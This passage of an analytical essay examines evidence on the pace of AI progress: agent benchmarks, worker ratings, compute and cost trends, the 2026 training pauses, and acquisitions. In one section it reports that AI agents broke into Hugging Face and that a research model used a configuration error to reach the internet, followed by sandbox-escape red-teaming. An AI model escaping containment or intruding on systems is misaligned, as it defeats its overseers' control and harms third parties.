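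OpenAI's researchers nevertheless value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep the best coding agents. In another poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The trades were hypothetical, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, but so many experienced daily users are unlikely to be completely wrong about the agents' value.

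### Passing the tests without doing the job

METR had warned from the start that its tasks were tidier than real work. Its 2025 paper listed systematic differences, which Witkin quotes at length: a program scores every task, nobody else is working on it, resources are rarely scarce and a mistake rarely has serious consequences. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the suite, and Witkin stresses that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. The paper also found, however, that success had risen at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. That would mean agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks, but the gap isn't growing.

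Human reviewers may also reject code that passes automatic tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that the projects could not use as it was, because it had too few tests, was badly formatted or was poorly written. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later METR study found that project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the automatic tests.

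Rejections on this scale lower useful performance but don't necessarily change its growth rate. If maintainers always reject half of the passing solutions, a model's share of usable solutions doubles from 20% to 40% when its test score doubles from 40% to 80%. Benchmarks exaggerate the pace of progress only if the rejected share grows, for instance because developers train models to pass tests and neglect everything else. METR's November update, in which models designed AI tests that its researchers judged useless, shows that a gap between test scores and useful work still existed in late 2026, but not whether it had widened.

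A task can be hard for AI agents even when it is easy to score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024, in 82 steps. METR estimated that they worked about 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed, mostly on ideas that failed. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 each on the same problem. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up under careful checking, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

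The contest has a clear goal and a precise score, so messiness can't explain such small gains. The hard part is finding an improvement that other people missed in hundreds of hours of work. The comparison may be a little unfair to the models, because they began with a highly optimised program, while the human estimate also covers earlier and possibly easier steps. Even so, the newer models made real gains, while the older ones made none.

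### Ratings from experienced workers

Most of this evidence comes from programming and AI research. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested models on a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They began with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a language model might reduce the time needed by at least 10%. They then gave each of 12,078 written examples of these tasks to five models from a pool of 41.

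People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without changes, 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 that it was better. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The share of acceptable answers ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the written side of installation, maintenance and repair.

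The success rate was only 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long, whereas at OpenAI it fell by 11 points when the length doubled. The study's title likens progress to a wave when success falls steeply with length, because better models suddenly master tasks that were out of reach. When success falls gently, progress is more like a tide, and performance rises a little on every task at once.

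Frontier models' success rate on tasks that take about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues measure the same improvement in two ways. The failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, which seems slow, but the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than almost any of METR's estimates.

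Both follow from the flat curve of success rate against task length. Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so models that gain eight or nine points a year double their time horizon, the task length at which they reach a given success rate, every few months. A time horizon means little when the curve is this flat. The published curve for all models combined crosses 50% at about 100 hours and 80% at less than three seconds. Three seconds clearly understates what these models can do, so the success rate is a better summary.

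The halving time is also easier to use. If models fail at 30% of tasks in late 2025 and the rate halves every two and a half years, they will fail at 15% in early 2028 and 7.5% in the second half of 2030. That would be steady improvement, with no single year in which most office work suddenly became automatable. Mertens and colleagues call such projections an upper bound on progress, since scaling may slow. But their data end in 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so a bound based on earlier rates may be too low.

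The study probably overstates the models' abilities in other ways too. The researchers kept only tasks that seemed suited to language models and wrote out the necessary information, which removes much of the untidiness of a real job. The raters also judged whether a hypothetical manager would accept the answers, and nobody had to rely on them. A lawyer reading a plausible summary of a contract, for example, may approve it without noticing a missing clause.

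### Experiments with programmers

Randomised trials avoid this problem by measuring how long the whole job takes. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

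This result probably arose because the tools of early 2025 were little help to people who already knew the code so well, and because checking and correcting the tools' output took time. The National instead attributes it to organisational bottlenecks, such as the need to redesign workflows and connect models to company data, but that is an odd reading of an experiment in which individuals worked on their own familiar projects.

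The figure is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026 METR published results from a second round, in which developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both estimates are consistent with no effect. METR considered them unreliable because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably removed some tasks where AI helps most. The change from slower to probably faster in about a year is still consistent with real improvement, and it shows that such trials go out of date quickly.

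AI can speed up programming without increasing finished software by as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

People still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users, and these steps can limit output even if AI writes flawless programs. Some of the extra activity may also have gone into projects nobody needed. The study is a good reason to distrust counts of code as a measure of progress, including the eightfold rise at Anthropic, but it can't show that the models have stopped getting better at programming.

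### Slow capability or slow adoption

AI's effect is hardest to see in the economy as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. US productivity has grown faster in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They also report that AI use is growing rapidly, although most firms still use it little or not at all. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026.

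People use generative AI in so few working hours that its effect on total output should be small, however good the models are. The National cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that people used it in 5.7% of all working hours by August 2025. If it made them 50% more productive in those hours, total output would rise by less than 3%, spread over the nearly three years since ChatGPT's release. If it doubled their productivity in those hours, output would still rise by less than 6%, so it would be hard to tell from economic statistics whether the models were mediocre or excellent.

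Factory owners had access to electricity long before they rearranged their buildings around separate electric motors, and most of the benefit came after they did. Companies today have similar work to do, because their data sit in old systems and nobody has decided who answers for an AI agent's mistakes. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for autonomous work won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. On this account, useful progress lags behind test results because organisations are slow to change, and it could continue for years even if models stopped improving.

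But slow adoption can't explain every failure. Agents also fail at OpenAI, where the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October and more than two thirds ran at least four at once. The company builds the tools, and its staff know the technology as well as anyone. A 25% success rate on code for running finished models must mean that the agents, the information they receive or the requests are inadequate. Adoption doesn't affect METR's experiments or the ratings by experienced workers either, because everyone in them used the models. Evidence of this kind should carry more weight than economic statistics in judging the pace of progress.

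Researchers could separate the two explanations by drawing tasks at random from everything a group of workers does, including tasks nobody would think of delegating. They would give the same tasks to each new model and have the people who need the results judge them without knowing which model did the work. If success on these tasks barely rose while benchmark scores rose sharply, the benchmarks would be overstating progress. If success rose quickly but the workers' output did not, the obstacle would be how organisations use the models. Researchers could also compare companies that keep an old model with similar ones that upgrade. Any productivity gains at the companies that kept the old model would have to come from using it better. OpenAI and Google already have much of the data for the first comparison, but their published rates cover only the tasks people chose to delegate.

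## How much of the progress is bought with more computing power and money

As AI systems improved on tests and at real work, their developers spent several times more on computing each year. Capability can therefore rise steadily even while each dollar buys less improvement. If so, the steady rise can continue only as long as spending keeps multiplying.

Economists have found this pattern in other industries. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split long-run growth into two factors:

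growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Their best-known case is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept up this pace for decades, but came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of the work, says that research productivity, meaning each researcher's contribution to the growth rate, fell by about 6.8% a year. At that rate productivity halves every ten years, so the industry has to double its research staff each decade to keep the same pace.

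Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply, questions why anyone should expect exponential growth. After 25 doublings, a chip has about 33.5 million times as many transistors, so the next doubling adds 33.5 million times as many as the first did. With 18 times as many researchers, each one adds about 1.9 million times as many transistors as before, which does not suggest that ideas are running out. This calculation and Bloom's are both correct but use different scales, as in the ImageNet dispute. Bloom's is more useful for forecasting because it shows how fast inputs must grow to sustain a trend.

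### The growth of compute and spending

OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, an influential early estimate from 2018, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which had trained for less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. In later counts that covered more systems, the doubling time for the 2010s was closer to six months, partly because AlphaGo Zero was an outlier.

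Epoch AI gives these current rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models (since 2020) | 5 times |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar (since 2023) | 1.49 times |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter (since 2024) | 2.5 times |

The first three figures are consistent with each other. A developer who spends 3.5 times as much on chips that give 1.49 times as much performance per dollar gets 5.2 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth and better chips for the rest. The split is rough because the figures cover different periods.

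Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Each year still adds much more computing capacity than the last, but training compute is growing twice as fast as the supply of chips, which can't go on for long. If the largest training run takes up 1% of the world's AI computing capacity this year, and capacity grows as fast as sales, the largest run would take up 2% next year and all of it in less than seven years.

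Capital spending supports Epoch's figures. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $151 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023, $246 billion in 2024 and a little over $400 billion in 2025, an increase of nearly two thirds each year. If chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, spending on chips has to rise by 68% a year for the computing power sold to grow 2.5 times annually. The comparison is rough because the four companies' spending also covers offices and warehouses.

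### Effective compute

Better methods let developers get more out of the same chips. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a developer trains one model with 10^26 operations and, a year later, another with 5 × 10^26. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a sixth over that year, the second run is equivalent to 3 × 10^27 operations with the old methods. This effective compute is 5 × 6 = 30 times that of the first run, and physical compute accounts for 47% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. If methods improve threefold instead of sixfold, effective compute grows 15 times and physical compute accounts for 59%.

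Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ by far more than this.

| What the estimate tracks | Models from | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a given loss in pretraining | 2012–2023 | about 3 times |
| Compute needed for a given capability, from record-setting models | up to 2025 | about 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
| The same, from the models with the best methods | up to 2025 | about 9 times (range 3 to 40) |
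| Smallest training run that matches an existing score | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The lowest figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted scaling laws to language models with an extra term for improvement over time. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, and that growth in compute had contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods had. Their measure covers only pretraining, so it leaves out what developers have since learned about reasoning.

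*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses test scores instead, which also reflect the later stages of training. Its main difficulty is that compute and methods improved at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them raised the scores. To separate them, the researchers compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share a training recipe. Within a family, ability C rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute F:

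C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much ability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models is 0.168. Using that value, the researchers worked out b for each record-setting model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

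The estimate of k is the weak point, because only three model families, of four models each, had enough data, and they gave different values. The last column of this table is calculated on the assumption that training compute grows fivefold each year.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain per year | Share of progress due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 49% |
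| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 33% |

A low k means that compute explains little of the observed progress, so the rest counts as algorithmic progress. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. The efficiency estimates differ fivefold, but the share of progress due to compute stays between a third and a little over half, which is probably the more useful result.

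The estimate of 9 times a year comes from the same data but follows the models with the highest b at each date. These are not always the most capable models, because a company can set a capability record with mediocre methods by training a large enough model.

The estimates of 16 to 60 times instead measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. They come from finding the smallest training run that has reached each score on a general index and tracking how fast that minimum falls. The median rate across score levels is about 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold. Rates for individual levels range from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so a few unusual models can change the result a great deal.

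Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because of distillation. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 100 units of compute, then uses 2 units to train an equally good student model on the teacher's outputs. The student's training run looks 50 times as efficient, although the company used 102 units in all. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out distilled models for this reason. Followers also know that the goal is reachable, and may tune their models to well-known tests. Some reach the same score with less training because their models reason for longer before answering, which moves part of the computation to inference. Multiplying fivefold growth in physical compute by 60 therefore doesn't show that effective compute at the frontier grows 300 times a year.

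Even the division between compute and methods may be less clear than in the formula. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 to changes that help large models much more than small ones, above all the switch to the Transformer. If this is right, some of the apparent progress in methods comes from larger training runs and would shrink if the runs stopped growing.

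### If compute grew more slowly

The same formula roughly estimates how much progress at the frontier depends on growing compute. With the average k, fivefold growth in compute adds 0.27 units of ability a year, and better methods add 0.30. On Epoch's present scale, where 0.84 units equal 20 points, the two together add 13.5 points a year. This is close to the measured 14, but the match is not independent evidence because b includes whatever compute doesn't explain.

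| Yearly growth of training compute | Points from compute | Points from methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 6.4 | 7.1 | 13.5 |
| 2.5 times (the growth of chip sales) | 3.7 | 7.1 | 10.7 |
| None | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Progress would slow by about a fifth if training compute grew only as fast as the supply of chips, and by nearly half if it stopped growing. These are probably underestimates, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. But AI might speed up the search for methods enough to make up the difference. In its investigation at Anthropic, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's acceleration.

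### The cost of running the models

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues) found that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running benchmarks at the frontier rises 3- to 18-fold. At those rates, a frontier result that costs $1,000 this year would cost $100 to $200 next year, but next year's best result would cost $3,000 to $18,000. The price falls because of competition, cheaper chips and better methods. The researchers think better methods account for about a threefold improvement a year.

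The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles provided an early example of the growing amount of computation needed for higher scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on them, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The gain of about 12 percentage points therefore took more than seven doublings of compute.

Toby Ord, who expects progress to slow from 2027, argues that recent gains come mostly from this kind of spending. In his analysis, reinforcement learning improves a model's answers only modestly when they stay the same length, and the larger gain comes from teaching the model to use much longer reasoning well. That reasoning costs money every time the model is used. A company that spends an extra $1 billion on pretraining and then answers 10 billion questions adds 10 cents to the cost of each. It can't spread the cost of longer reasoning like this, because each new question needs its own reasoning.

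Researchers at Epoch reply that the burden is temporary. A capability may need very long reasoning when it first appears, but later models reach the same level with fewer tokens and lower prices. The rates from *The Price of Progress* suggest how long this takes. If a new capability costs three times as much to use as last year's best, and its price then falls tenfold a year, it becomes as cheap as last year's best within six months. If it costs 18 times as much and the price falls only fivefold a year, that takes about 21 months.

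Epoch's reply is convincing for anyone who can wait a year, but it doesn't fully answer Ord. The newest capabilities could become increasingly expensive even while every older one gets cheaper. Records would then keep rising only on work valuable enough to justify the expense. A mathematician might spend $1 million on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but few people would spend $1,000 to have a contract summarised. A fair comparison between two years should therefore report scores at a fixed cost as well as the best scores at any cost.

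### Power, memory, data and finance

Electricity is the most visible limit on further growth. The largest AI data centres need nearly a gigawatt of power, roughly as much as a million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a data centre this large in about two years, and it expects current trends to continue through 2030. But its figures for individual sites suggest some slowing. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be growth of about 2.2 times a year, less than half the growth rate of training compute. Developers could make up some of the difference by linking several sites or training for longer.

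The supply of memory is harder to expand quickly because new factories take years to build. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory to feed them data, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. A shortage that began in late 2025 drove up the price of memory in ordinary computers too, because the manufacturers had moved production lines to memory for AI chips.

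Data may limit pretraining sooner than chips do. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens. Meta had trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion that spring. If training compute grows 5 times a year and training text grows with the square root of compute, as in Hoffmann's scaling law, the amount of text has to grow about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, a developer that used 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would need the whole stock by early 2028. Progress would continue after the text ran out, because developers can use the same text several times, have models write new text, or rely more on reinforcement learning, but it would depend more on methods that are newer and less predictable.

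Money is probably the firmest limit. If training costs keep growing 3.5 times a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $43 billion in three years and more than $500 billion in five. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November 2026, in the largest stock market listing on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A single training run would cost that much in about three and a half years. Revenue may grow fast enough to fund some of this increase, but if training costs grow more slowly, progress at the frontier will slow unless faster improvement in chips or methods compensates.

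### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down by choice. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI noted that some of its research continued.

In September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet. The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns,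 as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and added that "Progress will still seem fast". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

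| Company | What it held back | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | two weeks | resumed |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August | resumed |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | – | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
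| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks | on hold until January at the earliest |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | not announced | paused |

Anthropic's delay is only partial because its smaller research runs are continuing, which will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety work and is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January.

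These pauses are short compared with the trends they interrupt. At 14 index points a year, a six-week pause delays about 1.6 points of progress and an 11-day pause about 0.4. Even if Anthropic was improving twice as fast, the six-week pause would set it back by little more than three points. The uncertainty interval for a single frontier model is about six points wide, so outsiders could easily miss the delay in the index.

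A new waiting period may matter more in the long run. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. The company finished training three internal models between July and October, about one every five weeks. If each had advanced the frontier, the rule would have kept it out of that research for roughly two fifths of the time before the next one was finished. But researchers could have kept using the previous model during the wait, so the loss would have been much smaller.

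Longer pauses would hurt a company that acts alone. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it often doesn't know whether other laboratories follow similar standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI therefore proposes shared capability thresholds, probably based on perplexity, which developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants laws that set speed limits, but rejects a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable.

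### Choice or exhaustion

A slowdown by choice would look much like any other on a graph of record scores, but companies' spending and use of chips would differ. When a field runs out of ideas, companies keep increasing their spending, and each doubling of compute brings less progress than the one before. A shortage of chips or money slows the growth of compute without changing how much progress a doubling brings. A company that holds back by choice has chips it could use for a larger training run, and progress should pick up soon after it decides to resume.

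Companies also have a motive to blur the difference between a delay for safety and a disappointing training run, because the delay sounds better. In the autumn of 2026, the other evidence mostly supported their account. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in the months before the delay as they had earlier, and OpenAI's perplexity figures had improved steeply during the year. Much of this evidence comes from the companies' own data.

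The effects of the delay may not appear in public benchmarks until well into 2027. Anthropic's next large model will arrive at least six weeks late, and during the pause on releases, public scores could stay flat even as the company's internal models improve. An analyst who fits a trend using only release dates would count both the late model and the flat scores as slower progress. Dating each model by the end of its training would remove most of the error caused by held-back releases, but companies rarely publish those dates.

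## What company acquisitions and valuations show

The purchase of an AI laboratory is evidence of fast progress only to the extent that it would have been less likely if progress were slow. Outsiders who distrust the AI companies' own data sometimes look at such spending instead. When a large company pays billions of dollars for a small laboratory, its managers clearly expect something in return, and they may have seen unpublished results.

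### How much one purchase should change an opinion

Suppose someone thinks AI progress is equally likely to be speeding up, steady or slowing, and guesses the chance of a large acquisition within a year in each case. The guesses in the table are invented. After the year, this person applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each case's starting probability by the chance they had guessed, in that case, for what happened (a large acquisition or none), then scaling the results to add up to 100%.

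| Pace of progress | Starting probability | Chance of a large deal | Probability after a deal | Probability after a year without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | 33% | 0.8 | 44% | 17% |
| Steady | 33% | 0.6 | 33% | 33% |
| Slowing | 33% | 0.4 | 22% | 50% |

A deal raises the probability of a speed-up from 33% to 44%, a small change for an event that may get a week of business coverage. A year without a deal would lower the probability by more, but the press rarely reports that no purchase took place. Anyone who counts only the deals will therefore become more confident in a speed-up, whether or not one is happening.

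The effect almost disappears if rich companies buy something nearly every year. If the chances of a deal are 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90, seeing one raises the probability of a speed-up by less than one percentage point.

Five deals with the chances in the table would raise it to 79% if the deals were independent. They rarely are, because the same few companies do most of the buying, they copy one another, and high share prices make all their purchases easier at once. A wave of purchases could even be a sign of a slowdown, because weak start-ups run out of money and sell themselves when progress slows.

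### The main deals

Company filings and announcements confirm few of the best-known prices. Most of the others come from journalists' sources.

| Date | Buyer and target | Price | Status of the price | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Google, DNNresearch | $44 million | reported | three researchers |
| January 2014 | Google, DeepMind | $400–650 million | reported | a research laboratory |
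| March 2024 | Microsoft, Inflection | about $650 million | reported | most of the staff and a licence |
| June 2024 | Amazon, Adept | at least $330 million | reported | founders, other staff and a licence |
| August 2024 | Google, Character.AI | about $2.7 billion | reported | founders, some researchers and a licence |
| June 2025 | Meta, Scale AI | about $14.3 billion | reported; Scale AI confirmed a valuation above $29 billion | a 49% stake and the chief executive |
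| July 2025 | Google, Windsurf | about $2.4 billion | reported | the chief executive, some researchers and a licence |
| August 2026 | SpaceX, Cursor | $60 billion | confirmed | a coding product, its users and its staff |
| September 2026 | Nvidia, Hugging Face | $12.93 billion | confirmed | a site where developers share AI models |

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up DNNresearch after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Google bought the company, which had no product. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind also bid for it. Google later bought DeepMind, only weeks after DeepMind had shown its Atari-playing program.

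In 2024 and 2025, buyers mostly gave product-related reasons for their deals. Microsoft wanted Inflection's team to work on its Copilot assistant, Amazon wanted Adept's team to build software agents, and Google wanted Windsurf's team to work on coding agents. Google also rehired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, from Character.AI as a researcher. Meta said Scale AI would help it produce training data.

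SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. It aims to build more advanced AI tools, including for coding, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Nvidia, which is buying Hugging Face, promised to leave the site open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*.

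### What else explains them

Google bought DNNresearch and DeepMind mainly for their staff. Very few people knew how to train deep networks in 2013, and a company that needed them could pay nearly $15 million per person even if it expected the field to advance at an ordinary pace. Buying a team also keeps it from a rival, and Google had competition for both purchases.

The licence-and-hire deals also have a legal explanation. The buyer hires the founders and researchers it wants, and pays the start-up a large fee to license its technology. The start-up passes much of the fee to its investors and survives as a smaller company. Because the buyer hasn't bought the company, it can usually avoid notifying the competition authorities and waiting for approval. However, in September 2024 the British regulator ruled that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger it could review, then cleared the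 deal. Meta's 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI also didn't give it control of the company.

Several sellers had their own reasons to make a deal. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have meant devoting a lot of attention to raising money for its models. This is equally consistent with a frontier advancing too fast for small companies to keep up and with slow progress that gets more expensive every year. Windsurf had a provisional $3 billion agreement with OpenAI, and Google made its offer when that agreement lapsed. The price may reflect how much Google wanted to keep the team from OpenAI, as well as its opinion of coding agents.

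Cursor offered SpaceX access to customers. SpaceX had praised Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers", according to The Yeshiva World's *SpaceX Entering AI Arms Race With $60 Billion Acquisition*. SpaceX also needed people because its AI division had lost dozens of engineers and data-training staff. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) calls the deal an admission that SpaceX was behind in coding. A company can fall behind its rivals whether the field is moving quickly or slowly.

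Capital was also cheap for SpaceX. It announced the purchase of Cursor two trading days after its stock market debut, when its value was heading towards $2.7 trillion, and paid with its own shares. Europa Press' *SpaceX formaliza la adquisición de Cursor por 52.000 millones* (2026) reports that it used 389.29 million shares, about 3% of the company. At the closing price on 30 November, they were worth $53.7 billion. An April agreement had let SpaceX either buy Cursor or pay it $10 billion for working together, so buying it cost about $50 billion more. Cursor's annualised revenue was $3 billion at the end of April. A price of 20 times revenue is high, but sales had risen by half in two months, and a buyer could justify the price by that growth without any view about the pace of AI research.

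Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is even less informative about AI progress. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains or runs models, and owning the site where developers find open models could help it sell more chips.

A high price doesn't guarantee that the buyer will reach the frontier either. In spring 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted five companies that had been able to afford to develop a cutting-edge model, and judged that Meta, xAI and Google were not getting success for their money. xAI couldn't make use of one of its giant data centres and was handing it to Anthropic. By contrast, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that money often leads directly to better frontier models. By December he considered Google one of the two leaders and thought OpenAI was dropping out of the race. People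 who follow the industry closely thus reached conflicting judgments about Google.

### The expert-systems boom

Companies have also been confident about AI shortly before a collapse. In the early 1980s, the most promising commercial AI programs were expert systems. Their developers interviewed specialists and wrote the specialists' knowledge down as rules, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, consider this infection". One system, XCON, checked and completed customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

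By 1985 companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, mostly on in-house departments. General Motors bought a stake in Teknowledge, a leading developer of expert systems, in 1984. The market for Lisp machines, computers designed to run the programming language AI researchers usually used, was worth about half a billion dollars when it collapsed in 1987. Many companies that had built expert systems found them expensive to maintain and abandoned them over the following years.

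Large investors' enthusiasm therefore looked much the same in 1984 and in 2013. Results in vision, speech and games soon showed that the early buyers of deep learning were right, but their decision to buy did not distinguish them from the investors of 1984. Both periods also had warnings. Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank told their colleagues in 1984 that an "AI winter" might follow the excitement, and Gary Marcus was already publishing doubts about deep learning in 2012.

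The technical record was a better guide than Google's purchase of DNNresearch, which added little information. Before the purchase, deep networks had already cut errors on standard tests of speech and image recognition by about a third. Expert systems had real successes, but they had not improved year after year on any comparable public test. They also needed more human labour as they grew. XCON eventually had thousands of rules, and its staff had to change a large share of them every year. Neural networks improved with more data and faster chips, both of which were getting cheaper. An attentive observer could have noticed this difference in 2013, though nobody could have known how much further neural networks would improve.

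Failed investments don't prove slow progress either. Lisp machines lost their market largely because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to do the same work for much less money, so rapid progress in computing contributed to their failure. IBM's Watson Health business was unsuccessful even though deep learning was advancing quickly when IBM invested in it. In 2015 and 2016, IBM agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for two health-data companies, Merge and Truven, to support its Watson system. It sold most of Watson Health in 2022, reportedly for little more than $1 billion.

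### Share prices as forecasts of profit

An acquisition takes place once, but investors revalue a listed company every day. What they try to predict is its profit. If profits grow at a constant rate g for ever and investors require a yearly return of r, a company's value is:

value = next year's profit / (r − g)

With a profit of $50 billion, growth of 5% and a required return of 8%, the company is worth about $1.67 trillion. If the required return rises to 9%, perhaps because interest rates have gone up, the value falls by a quarter to $1.25 trillion, although nothing about the company or its models has changed.

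Capability affects a company's valuation only through profit, and better models don't always bring more profit. If several laboratories offer equally good models, competition may pass most of the benefit to customers. News of progress can even lower a share price. In January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could build a strong reasoning model cheaply. Investors feared that more efficient AI development would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

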